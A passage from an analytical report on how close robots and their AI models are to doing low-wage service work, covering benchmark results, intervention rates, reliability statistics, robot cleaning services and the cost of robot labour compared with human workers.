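Holson's household tests show how fast robots can improve, but not whether they can work in new places. In September 2025, he posted 15 tasks at bronze, silver and gold levels, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt, and demonstrated them himself. He expected someone to complete a few bronze tasks in the first month or two, but thought the hardest tasks might take a year or 18 months. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, including washing a window and using a dog waste bag. Another company, Sunday Robotics, rolled up matched socks.

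Holson called the results "incredibly impressive" but told Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimated that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data, so days of recording become weeks or months.

Two later results make that estimate look less discouraging. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data, so five months of progress saved about as much data as one of Holson's steps would add. π0.7 also did several of Holson's tasks, including making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out, about as well as models Physical Intelligence had fine-tuned for each task. But neither set of tests changed the table, the lighting and the sock, so his objection still applies.

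The most direct evidence from real robots comes from Ai and colleagues' tests in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. The robot received 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away, using furniture and cleaning up spills. It followed a large majority of the instructions and did much better than the company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6. This is evidence that the skills carry over to new places, but six rooms is a small sample, the company ran the test itself, and following most of the instructions in a sequence is easier than finishing the whole job.

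An outside test used more varied rooms, but only in simulation. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, every one in a new scene with a different room, layout and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

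Performance varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a cart, and every model could walk the robot across a new room to its goal. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished an attempt with even one item of laundry in the washing machine. The models mostly lacked skill in handling dishes and cloth, which a kitchen or a hotel laundry needs. New rooms alone can't explain the failures, since the models did well at other tasks in new rooms. The test is weaker evidence about VLAs, which learn handling skills from demonstrations.

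The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, reported that four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space in another simulated test. All four did worse than one specialised model at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a pot but held it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles. All four also lost points when the testers added noise to the camera images or partly blocked the view, and GPT-6.1 Sol lost nearly four times as many as Claude Opus 5.5. A greasy lens in a restaurant kitchen would cause the same problem.

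The two kinds of model therefore have complementary strengths, and developers can combine them. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. A language model could interpret an unfamiliar room and direct a VLA trained to pick up plates. The VLA's own training would still determine whether it could pick up a particular plate in that room's light.

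Language models are also improving very quickly at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over about a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, but Playground calculates that if the recent pace continues for another year, the best system will succeed at about 90% of the hardest tasks in one prominent real-robot test. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but with progress this fast, a failure in 2025 is poor evidence of what robots will be able to do in 2027.

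### What would settle the dispute

The table sorts the main results by what was new to the robot and how much help it had.

| Result | What was new | Help with the new task, robot or place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1, three tasks | Task and robot | About one hour of robot data per task | 99% success |
| GEN-1.5, ten short tasks | Task | One demonstration | 59% success |
| π0.7, folding shirts | Robot | None | 80% success |
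| π0.7, air fryer | Task and place | Spoken coaching | Much better than without coaching |
| π0.7, six rooms | Place | None | Followed most instructions |
| Holson's tasks | Task | Hundreds of demonstrations per task, by his account | 11 of 15 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, simulation | Place | Five practice attempts per task | 61% success |

None of these results shows how often a real robot finishes a whole service job in a building it has never seen. An independent tester could measure this by choosing, for example, 50 hotels, restaurants and homes and keeping them secret from the developers. Each robot would arrive with its software fixed and attempt a set list of jobs with the objects there. The tester would compare its success rate with its rate in a familiar building, then repeat the test after the developers had recorded an hour of demonstrations on site for each task.

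The number of places matters more than the number of attempts in each. Suppose one room in ten contains something that stops the robot, such as a glass table that its cameras misread. A test in six rooms would have a 53% chance of missing the problem, while a test in 50 rooms would have about a 0.5% chance.

If robots did almost as well in the new places without any local recordings, Levine's view would be largely right. If they did much worse even after an hour of recording per task, that would favour Goldberg and Brooks. The results so far make it seem most likely that robots will fall in between, often struggling at first but improving after a little local training.

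If robots need new recordings in each new setting, they would affect some occupations much sooner than others. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, each needing an hour of recording per setting. A hotel with 300 nearly identical rooms could prepare a robot in about 20 hours. A care agency whose aides visit 300 different homes would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work by one person.

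## Whether robots are reliable and fast enough to work without constant help

Developers usually report a robot's success rate, the share of attempts at a single task that succeed. An employer cares more about how much work the robot does in an hour and how often someone has to help it. A robot with a 99% success rate might work alone all day or need help every hour, depending on how many objects it handles and whether it can fix its own mistakes.

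### From success rates to interventions

Suppose that cleaning a room takes 100 handling steps, such as lifting a pillow or putting a cup on a tray. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and the robot cannot correct them, it finishes the room without an error with probability *p*^100. That is 37% if each step is 99% reliable and 90% if each step is 99.9% reliable. Testing a single step 20 times would hardly distinguish these two robots, even though their success rates over a whole room are so different.

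The ability to recover from errors changes the result. If the robot notices and fixes a share *r* of its errors, a person only has to deal with the rest. A robot that performs *n* steps an hour then needs

interventions per hour = *n* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

The table applies this to a robot that performs 120 steps an hour.

| Reliability of each step | Errors the robot fixes itself | Chance of finishing 100 steps without help | Interventions per hour |
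|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 31% | 50% | 0.83 |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 0.12 |
| 99.9% | None | 90% | 0.12 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 0.012 |

If a robot corrects nine out of ten of its own errors, it needs help as rarely as if it made a tenth as many. Either improvement reduces interventions in an eight-hour shift from nearly ten to about one. Real errors tend to cluster, for example in a room with an unusual lamp, so a robot would probably finish more rooms without help than the table suggests but need help repeatedly in a few.

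The 31% in the table is the best recovery rate in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026). The study ran four models on a cheap tabletop arm, with 320 trials of tasks such as packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Average success ranged from 33% to 56%, and the models recovered from between 3% and 31% of their failures. The 31% represents only 8 recoveries in 26 opportunities, and the arm's imprecise motors probably lowered all the models' scores. Generalist says its GEN-1 robots have dealt with a badly held washer in several ways, which suggests that newer models recover more often, but the company has not published a recovery rate.

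A robot also has to notice its mistakes. Yu and Qiu found that the best model had lost track of the situation in nearly half of its failed trials. For example, a robot may try to carry an object that it never picked up. Such a robot will not correct the error or call for help, so someone has to check its work.

Robots also cannot undo some errors. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated robot that dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on a plate. The test counted this as a success because the bowl ended up in the right place, but in a restaurant the bowl might have broken.

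### What a run without failures proves

Companies often publish recordings of a robot doing a task many times in a row. If the robot's true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. That chance is about 5% when *f* is 3/*n*, so after *n* attempts without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the "rule of three."

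Generalist published several such runs for GEN-1. The robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times without intervention, which puts the failure rate below about 0.17%. It folded 86 T-shirts in a row, which only puts the rate below about 3.5%. At 120 operations an hour, those limits allow at most 0.2 and 4.2 interventions an hour. Establishing a 99% success rate takes about 300 successes in a row, so the runs of 200 boxes and 100 phones were too short on their own.

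The rule holds only if the company did not choose the run after seeing the results. A robot that spoils one shirt in 20 has a 1.2% chance of folding the next 86 correctly. But if it keeps folding, it will produce a streak of 86 after about 1,600 shirts on average, and the company could publish only that part of the recording. Generalist did not explain how it chose its runs. But the block-packing result is hard to explain this way, because a robot that failed on one block in 200 would need to pack about 1.7 million blocks, on average, to get 1,800 right in a row.

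The same rule applies to time. GEN-1 also sorted car parts into kits for over an hour without help, but a single run of that length is consistent with a robot that needs help up to three times an hour on average.

GEN-1 is also fast. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. The 12 seconds cover only the folding, not fetching the next box. Generalist acknowledges that on some tasks the model would need to be faster or succeed more often to be useful to customers.

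### An outside test on a real arm

Tests by people who did not build the model are rarer. The most informative so far is the Physical AI Leaderboard (PhAIL) from Positronic Robotics, which makes open-source software for evaluating robots. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 papers on robot models and found that researchers typically made only 10 to 20 attempts under each condition and that none reported a margin of error. A robot that succeeds in 7 attempts out of 10 could have a true success rate between 40% and 89%.

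PhAIL's task is to move items from one bin to another, a common job in warehouses. Arkhangelskiy used one robot arm with a simple two-jaw gripper and four kinds of object: wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. He fine-tuned four publicly available models on the same 13 hours of demonstrations, using each developer's standard settings. A computer picked at random which model ran next, and the operator did not know which it was. The operator could intervene only to stop the robot for safety. Each run had a time limit of 30 seconds per item. The analysis covers about 990 runs, including 396 in which a person controlled the same arm remotely.

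The main result for each model is a curve, *F*(*t*), showing the share of items that it moved within *t* seconds. Items that the robot lost for good count as taking forever, so the curve of an unreliable robot levels off below 100%. A fast robot's curve rises steeply. Arkhangelskiy summarised speed and reliability together in one average:

average time = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − *F*(*t*)) d*t*

An item the robot never moves therefore counts as 240 seconds. The table combines these averages with the hourly figures from the results PhAIL published at its launch in March 2026.

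| Who or what did the work | Average seconds per item | Items per hour | Share of items moved in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | Not given | 1,331 | 100% |
| Person, by teleoperation | 10.5 | 330 | 100% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 77.7 | 64 | 48.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 77.2 | 60 | 47.7% |
| ACT | 100.9 | 44 | 35.0% |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 165.8 | 18 | 10.8% |

The best models took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the same robot remotely. Much of the delay came from a minority of items on which the robot got badly stuck. The comparison with remote operation is the fairest test of the software because both use the same arm, but an employer would compare the robot with a person working by hand, who moved about 20 times as many items an hour. Even working around the clock at 64 items an hour, the best model would move about 1,500 items in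 24 hours, compared with more than 10,000 for a person in eight.

By PhAIL's launch figures, the best model ran for an average of four minutes between failures or requests for help. That is about 15 interventions an hour, or one for every four items it moved. The average depends partly on the test's time limit, which ended most runs, and a longer limit would have raised it. At any speed, between 3.5% and 5.7% of operations ended with an item outside the work area. The operator also had to stop some runs for safety, most often with SmolVLA, although Arkhangelskiy gives two different figures for it, 18.6% and 12.2% of runs.

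GR00T's completion rate fell from 58% to 36% when the external camera was on the opposite side from the destination bin, because the other bin partly blocked the camera's view. Performance was also better on objects with more training data: the four models averaged 71 wooden spoons an hour after nearly six hours of demonstrations, but 35 batteries an hour after just over two. Batteries are smaller and may be harder to grip, so four objects are too few to show how much performance would improve with more data.

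These results are good evidence of what a business could have achieved with free models and little tuning in early 2026. They are weaker evidence about the best robots at the end of the year, because neither GEN-1 nor π0.7 took part. More careful fine-tuning might also have improved the scores. The leaderboard is open to new entries, so companies could have their models tested on the same arm.

### Trials in factories and warehouses

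Robots have done much better in some industrial trials, where the work is repetitive and developers can prepare for it. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If a robot handled 120 parts an hour at that rate, it would fail 4.8 times an hour. To need help only once in an eight-hour shift, it would have to fix about 97% of those failures itself. If the 96% includes parts that it dropped and picked up again, all 4.8 failures an hour would need a person.

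Figure has run the longest public demonstration. For eight days in May 2026, three of its humanoid robots sorted packages at a conveyor belt, picking each one up and turning its barcode face down. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reported that they worked 200 hours without a hardware failure. Figure had planned to stop after eight hours. Its chief executive said the company continued because the first day had no failures, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run*.

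Extending the test does not make it misleading, because a system that broke down every 67 hours on average would have only a 5% chance of lasting 200 hours, however long the test was meant to run. Figure also livestreamed the run, so it would have had trouble hiding a breakdown.

A count of hardware failures leaves out other problems. The company says its software automatically resets a robot that gets stuck, according to Particle's *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run*, but no outsider has audited the number of resets. A package put down the wrong way isn't a hardware failure either. If the robots had got 1% of the packages wrong, they would have made about 2,500 errors with no hardware failures.

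The run does show that a robot can work at human speed on a narrow task. Live in the Future's *Figure AI’s Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours* describes a ten-hour contest in which a student intern sorted 12,924 packages and the robot 12,732, a difference of 1.5%. Over the 200 hours, the three robots together averaged about 1,250 packages an hour, roughly the pace of one robot in the contest. This suggests they took turns, so it may take as many as three robots to keep one position running continuously. Covering the same hours would take more than four full-time human workers.

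An earlier Figure robot spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of progress in AI, it loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time. That averages about 72 parts an hour and 26 running hours a week. These totals show the robot did useful work over a long period, but they do not include how often BMW's or Figure's staff had to help it.

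In all three trials, the robot worked in a fixed area and received a steady supply of similar objects. A dishwasher's station in a large canteen is fairly close to this, but a hotel bathroom is not.

### The claim that robots fail at 88% of household tasks

Stanford HAI gives a much gloomier figure for household work, listing among its report's highlights that "Robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks". The number comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which the top team's system completed 12.4% of its attempts in simulated homes. The tasks are realistic in that researchers chose them by asking people what they wanted robots to do, but the figure does not measure how real robots perform in real homes.

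The AI Index contrasts the 12% with a success rate of 89.4% on another test, RLBench, and attributes the gap to laboratories being predictable and homes unpredictable. But RLBench is a simulation too. Its tasks are short, whereas people took over six minutes on average to demonstrate a task in the 2025 challenge, so errors that build up over many steps probably explain much of the gap.

The figure is also out of date. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results of the 2026 challenge, whose winners were announced in November. The winning team, The North Star, completed 48.2% of its attempts, and He and colleagues came second with 41.2%. A team of the same name had completed 7.6% the year before. The number of tasks doubled to 100, and the time limit fell from twice the average human time to one and a half times. On the 50 tasks used in both years,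 He and colleagues' system succeeded 38% of the time in their own tests, so easier new tasks cannot explain much of the improvement.

The competition mostly measures reliability on familiar tasks. Stanford (2026) provided 20,000 demonstrations, or 200 for each task, lasting 1,950 hours in total. With that much preparation, the best systems could do most of the tasks sometimes. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once in ten attempts, but succeeded in only 45% of all its attempts. In the organisers' test, which used private starting arrangements, an entry using the same method succeeded 32% of the time. He et al. also calculated that if they could keep the best result from all their past tests for each starting arrangement, their success rate would be 79.5%, nearly twice what any fixed version of the system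 achieved.

Average scores hide large differences between tasks. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a single model earned at least 75% of the available credit on 13 tasks and no credit on 8. This is somewhat encouraging for employers, who can give a robot the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people, but less so for a family that wants one robot to do all the housework.

Language models can improve reliability by planning the work. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports that π0.5 alone completed 7 of 100 attempts at five tasks from the challenge, such as picking up rubbish and making microwave popcorn. A system that used the language model Kimi K3 for planning completed 37. But this planning can be slow. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cited by He and colleagues, completed 37% of all 100 tasks but needed more than 400 minutes per task, including preparation.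 People demonstrated the same tasks in about six minutes each. Some of the preparation would not have to be repeated, and faster models would shorten the rest, but the approach is currently much too slow for a working kitchen.

### Interventions in ordinary workplaces

None of these results shows how often a robot needs help in an ordinary customer's hotel, laundry or restaurant. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Takeshi Ando, a researcher at Panasonic, points out that a robot can appear to work independently while relying on an engineer who keeps restarting it. Ando wants robotics papers to report how often people intervene and how long they spend teleoperating the robot.

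The most useful measure would be interventions per hour at sites the developer did not choose for being easy. It would have to count each time a remote operator takes over for a few seconds, a cleaner frees a stuck robot or staff redo its work. At PhAIL's rate of 15 interventions an hour, a robot would need someone close by all the time. One person could look after many robots if each needed help only once per shift, but the number would depend on how long each problem takes to fix.

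Collecting this evidence would not take long. By the rule of three, 24 hours of work without help, or three eight-hour shifts, would show with 95% confidence that a robot needs help less than once per shift. That result would apply only to one building on ordinary days. A tester who sent robots to 50 unfamiliar buildings to measure generalisation could also count interventions there, including during busy periods such as a Saturday dinner rush or the morning after a wedding.

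## What a robot costs per hour of useful work compared with a low-wage worker

An employer choosing between a robot and a cleaner has to compare what each costs for the same amount of finished work. The robot's purchase price is only part of that cost. Someone may have to supervise the robot, and a slow robot needs several hours to do what a person does in one.

### The formula

The cost per human-equivalent hour is what it costs to have a robot do the work a person would do in one hour:

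cost per human-equivalent hour = (*P*/*H* + *U* + *W*/*N*) ÷ *s*

Here *P* is the purchase price, *H* the number of hours the robot works before it wears out, *U* the upkeep per hour and *W* the operator's hourly wage. *N* is the supervision ratio, the number of robots one operator supervises at once, and *s* is the robot's speed relative to a person's.

Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and works 2,000 hours a year for three years. The purchase price comes to $3.33 per working hour. Annual upkeep at 15% of the price adds $1.50, and an operator who earns $20 an hour and looks after only this robot brings the total to $24.83. If the robot works at 40% of human speed, it needs two and a half hours to do what a person does in one, so an hour's worth of human work costs about $62. If the operator can look after ten such robots, that cost falls to about $17.

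Supervision and speed affect the cost per hour of useful work more than the price of the machine does. At 40% of human speed, even a free robot that never needed repairs would cost $50 per human-equivalent hour if it had its own operator, because the operator would spend two and a half hours on work that a person could do by hand in one. Robots save labour only if the number of robots per operator, multiplied by their speed as a fraction of human speed, is greater than 1. At 40% of human speed, that requires at least three robots per operator.

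The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | One operator per robot | One operator per ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | $62 | $17 |
| Robot costs $10,000 | $56 | $11 |
| Robot costs $50,000 | $80 | $35 |
| Robot lasts only one year | $79 | $34 |
| Robot works 1,000 hours a year | $74 | $29 |
| Robot works 4,000 hours a year | $56 | $11 |
| Operator earns $5 an hour | $25 | $13 |
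| Robot works at 20% of human speed | $124 | $34 |
| Robot works at 80% of human speed | $31 | $9 |

Halving a robot's price cuts the cost per hour of useful work by only a tenth when each robot has its own operator. Cheaper hardware matters much more once one operator looks after ten robots, because the machine and its upkeep then make up about 70% of the cost.

If payroll taxes, insurance and paid leave add $3 to a housekeeper's $17 hourly wage, the housekeeper costs $20 an hour. The robot in the example costs less than that once one operator can look after seven robots. That would be hard at current intervention rates. If a robot needed help 15 times an hour, as in the PhAIL test, and each problem took two minutes to fix, one operator could keep up with at most two robots.

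Estimates that leave out supervision and speed are far lower. Live in the Future's *A U.S. Factory Worker Costs $48.27 an Hour* (2026) puts the cost of a $100,000 humanoid at $5.11 an hour. It assumes the robot works 22 hours a day, 350 days a year, for five years, at human speed and without an operator. If the same robot worked 2,000 hours a year for three years at 40% of human speed, purchase and upkeep alone would cost about $60 for the amount of work a person does in an hour.

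Few service jobs could keep a robot busy for 22 hours a day. Hotels clean most rooms between morning checkout and afternoon check-in, so a robot that cleaned for five hours a day would work only 1,825 hours a year. But a laundry can run day and night. Suppose a laundry pays $10,000 for a folding station built around two of the $3,000 arms that Levine described, and runs it 4,000 hours a year. If one operator handled ten stations and each station worked at 40% of human speed, folding would cost about $8 per human-equivalent hour, less than half the cost of a worker.

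The speed in the formula should count only finished work. Hart (2026) reports in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of its tasks across 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. It succeeded in 67% of attempts at making a bed but only 40% at tidying toys. A robot that moved at 40% of human speed and finished 56% of its tasks would have an effective speed of about 22%. With ten robots per operator, that would raise the cost from $17 to about $30, before counting the time someone spends on the unfinished tasks.

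Travel adds to the cost of home cleaning. If an employee earning $20 an hour spends half an hour delivering and collecting a robot for a one-hour visit, that adds $10 per robot-hour. At 40% of human speed, the robot does 24 minutes' worth of human work in that hour, so the added cost is $25 per human-equivalent hour. A human cleaner has to travel too, but usually does more than 24 minutes of work per visit.

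### Hardware prices

The $20,000 in the example is the price of Neo, 1X's humanoid robot for homes. 1X also rents Neo for $499 a month with a six-month commitment, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026).

Tesla has indicated a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for its Optimus robot, Hart reports, but has not confirmed when people can buy it. The advertised price of a humanoid can also be well below the cost of one equipped for a particular job. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree launched its G1 humanoid in 2024 at a starting price of $16,000 for a basic version without dexterous hands. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up that builds its cleaning robots on Unitree hardware, spends $50,000 on each one, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

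Robot prices are falling fast. Live in the Future cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the price of cheaper humanoids fell from $50,000 to $30,000 in a single year. It also cites the research firm IDTechEx, which put the average price of a humanoid at $114,700 in 2024 and expects it to fall to $37,000 by 2030. In the example, cutting the robot's price from $50,000 to $20,000 would save $18 per human-equivalent hour at either supervision ratio. That saving is more than a housekeeper's hourly wage, but with one operator per robot, a human-equivalent hour would still cost $62.

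Neo's monthly rent looks cheap if the robot works many hours. An employer who used it for 167 hours a month would pay $3 an hour. A household that used it for an hour a day would pay almost $17 an hour. If the robot worked at 40% of a person's speed, the household would pay about $42 for the work a person does in an hour, which would be hard to justify on cost alone if a cleaner were available.

Those figures also depend on Neo working by itself. Merritt writes that it did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tested it in 2025. For harder jobs, such as cleaning a bathroom, the customer has to let a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset control the robot. At $20 an hour, the full $499 monthly fee would pay for only 25 hours of that employee's time. 1X can make money on the rental only if most customers need little remote help, or if it limits how much they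 get.

### What customers pay for robot cleaning

Tau began offering robot cleaning in San Francisco homes in late July 2026, at $30 per robot for a one-hour visit. One trained operator controls each robot throughout the visit, while AI helps it balance and move, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Tau acknowledges that its robots are slower and less capable than a human cleaner, Min reported in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*.

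Tau hasn't published how fast its robots work compared with people. If they work at 40% of human speed, the customer pays $75 for the amount of cleaning a person does in an hour. By November, the company was charging $60 for a weekly visit with two robots and $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). If visits still last an hour, weekly customers pay the same per robot as before, and one-time customers pay up to two-thirds more.

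When the MIT Technology Review reporter first tried the service, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. Tau blamed heat that had shut down the remote operator's equipment, and did not charge. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help. That reduces labour costs only if the operator can look after another robot in the meantime, and Tau had assigned one operator to each robot.

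A second San Francisco start-up, Gatsby, charges a flat $150 per apartment. According to Knutsson, in *Humanoid robot cleans first US apartment*, a typical visit takes one robot about three hours, which works out to $50 per robot-hour. Gatsby (2026) puts the usual price of a professional cleaning at $150 to $300, so its price is at the bottom of that range and doesn't greatly undercut human cleaners.

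Reports differ on how much Gatsby's robot does by itself. PYMNTS describes the service as autonomous, with no live operator. But Knutsson reports that, according to the company, only routine work is autonomous and a person can take over remotely for harder tasks. Gatsby does not claim autonomy in its press release, and its founder, Frishberg (2026), lists the ability to work autonomously in a real home as part of a platform the company is still building. The most likely explanation is that some reporters took "no human cleaner in the apartment" to mean "no human operator."

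The price also can't be used to work out how much labour the service saves. At $50 per robot-hour, Gatsby could give every robot a full-time operator and still cover the $24.83 in the example, provided it kept the robots busy and delivered them cheaply. Calculating the saving would require the number of operator hours per visit, which Gatsby has not made public.

### Fees and training data

Tau's charge of $30 an hour probably doesn't cover its costs. The operator has to earn at least San Francisco's minimum wage, which Cryptopolitan gives as $19.61 an hour. A $50,000 robot that worked 2,000 hours a year for three years, with annual upkeep at 15% of its purchase price, would add $12.08 an hour. The total is $31.69 per robot-hour before payroll taxes, insurance, office space and the staff who bring the robot to the customer's door.

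Actual use has been far below 2,000 hours a year. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November. Even if two robots had gone to each of 200 visits, at $60 a visit, the revenue of $12,000 would have paid for less than a quarter of one robot.

Tau also records every visit in full through cameras on the robot's head and wrists, along with every command from the operator, and keeps the recordings indefinitely unless the customer asks it to delete them. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that, according to Tau's terms, recording "is why the service is priced the way it is." KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that Tau's website describes the video as "the training data."

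The business can make sense even if the cleaning loses money. A laboratory that has the same robot and operator practise in a mock kitchen pays the full $31.69 an hour. Tau recovers $30 of that and records training data in a real home, though it also has to pay for transport. PYMNTS cites an estimate from the head of a firm that specialises in real-world training data that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on data from such firms.

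The service is also a small-scale version of Levine's flywheel. Tau hopes to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that he expected to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029. With two robots per visit, 1,000 visits would produce about 2,000 hours of recordings a week, a fifth of what Generalist was adding in late 2025, though all of Tau's data would come from robots cleaning real homes.

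In China, the household-help platform 58.com and the robotics company X Square send a wheeled robot to homes together with a human cleaner. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026) gives the price as 149 yuan ($22) for three hours, or about $7 an hour for both, and describes such services as largely a data-gathering exercise. If the robot cost as much to own as the one in the example, the fee would leave little more than $2 an hour for the cleaner. The cleaner AFP interviewed said the robot had reduced her workload "a bit."

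A profitable price may be closer to what AGIBOT, a large Chinese humanoid maker, charges. Prices on its rental platform start at about $517 a day for a robot with a human operator, PYMNTS reports. That is around $65 an hour over an eight-hour day. Customers placed more than 5,500 orders in the first three months, mostly for corporate parties, shop promotions and livestreams, where they will pay for the robot's novelty.

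Low introductory prices are therefore poor evidence that robots can already undercut cleaners. Such prices could still affect workers if investors covered the losses for long enough, but there is little sign of such an effect at Tau so far. Koch told ABC News that many of the first customers had never or rarely used a cleaner, so the service "mainly just makes the market bigger" (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026).

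### Remote operators in lower-wage countries

A robot with no autonomy can take over a local job if someone in a lower-wage country controls it. A San Francisco hotel, for example, could pay a worker in Manila to clean its rooms through a robot. The local cleaner would lose the job even if the total amount of human work increased.

In Japan, robots made by Telexistence already restock drinks in FamilyMart convenience stores, and operators in Manila take over when a robot drops or misplaces a bottle. The robots do most of the restocking themselves, so an operator does not have to control each one constantly. Putting bottles on a shelf is a much more uniform task than cleaning a home.

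If the operator earns $5 an hour, the $62 cost in the example falls to about $25. If that operator can look after three robots, the cost falls to about $16, slightly less than with a $20-an-hour operator who looks after ten. Cheap remote labour therefore greatly reduces how autonomous a robot must be to compete with a local worker.

Remote control is slow, however. In the PhAIL test, it was about a quarter as fast as working by hand. At that speed, the example robot would cost about $40 per human-equivalent hour with an operator paid $5 an hour, and nearly $20 even if the operator were unpaid. Better robot hands and controls should reduce the slowdown. It would also be smaller for vacuuming, where the vacuum cleaner sets much of the pace.

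Distance also makes fine control harder. A signal through optical fibre takes at least a tenth of a second to travel from San Francisco to Manila and back, and cameras and computers add to the delay. The delay matters much more when an operator is trying to catch a slipping glass than when the operator is telling a robot which room to vacuum next. Operating robots from another country is therefore likely to suit those that control their own hands and need a person mainly to make decisions and occasionally help when they get stuck.

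Privacy is another obstacle to using overseas operators for robots in homes. The Gadgeteer reports that Tau's operators are employees at its own San Francisco facility, and that the company promises customers the live video goes only there. Tau would have to change that promise before hiring operators abroad. Remote video would raise fewer objections in a hotel laundry or in a restaurant kitchen after closing time.

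### Minimum wages and the decision to buy robots

If employers weigh robots against wages in this way, they should buy more robots where labour costs more. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, tested this for American manufacturers between 1992 and 2021. They linked confidential census data to customs records and counted a firm as adopting robots once it began importing them. The sample included about 240,000 single-site firms, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*.

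One study found that a 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average rate. Comparing high-wage and low-wage states would be misleading because they differ in many other ways, so the study compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where local economies are similar but minimum wages differ. This comparison gave an increase of 8.4%.

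The 8% increase is relative, so if 2% of firms would otherwise have adopted robots, the share rises to only 2.16%. The method may miss firms that bought imported robots from an American dealer. The study shows that higher wages encourage firms to buy robots, but it did not measure employment, so it does not show how many workers those robots displaced. Robert Seamans, one of the researchers, said the findings do not imply that minimum wages are "inherently harmful," according to NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* (2026).

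Studies of Chinese firms suggest that the effect of minimum wages on robot adoption depends on what robots can do and what they cost at the time. *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (2021) compared neighbouring cities on either side of provincial borders and found that higher minimum wages had a negligible effect from 2004 to 2007 but a much larger one in later years. Freeman, Liu and colleagues, in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, found larger effects in big firms and in industries with much routine work. Most service employers are small, and their work is less routine than a factory's, so they might respond less.

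Service employers also have cheaper options than a robot with arms. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* gives the example of Wendy's, which began installing ordering kiosks in 2017 after its labour costs rose. A touch-screen doesn't need an operator or a gripper, so a wage increase may lead a restaurant to automate the till long before the kitchen.

Low wages strongly protect workers from being replaced by robots like the one in the example. The table shows how many robots an operator earning $20 an hour would have to look after for each robot to cost the same as a local worker. The operator's wage is the same in every row because the operator could work somewhere else.

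| Employer's hourly cost for a local worker | Robots per operator needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $12 | Impossible |
| $15 | 17 |
| $20 | 6.3 |
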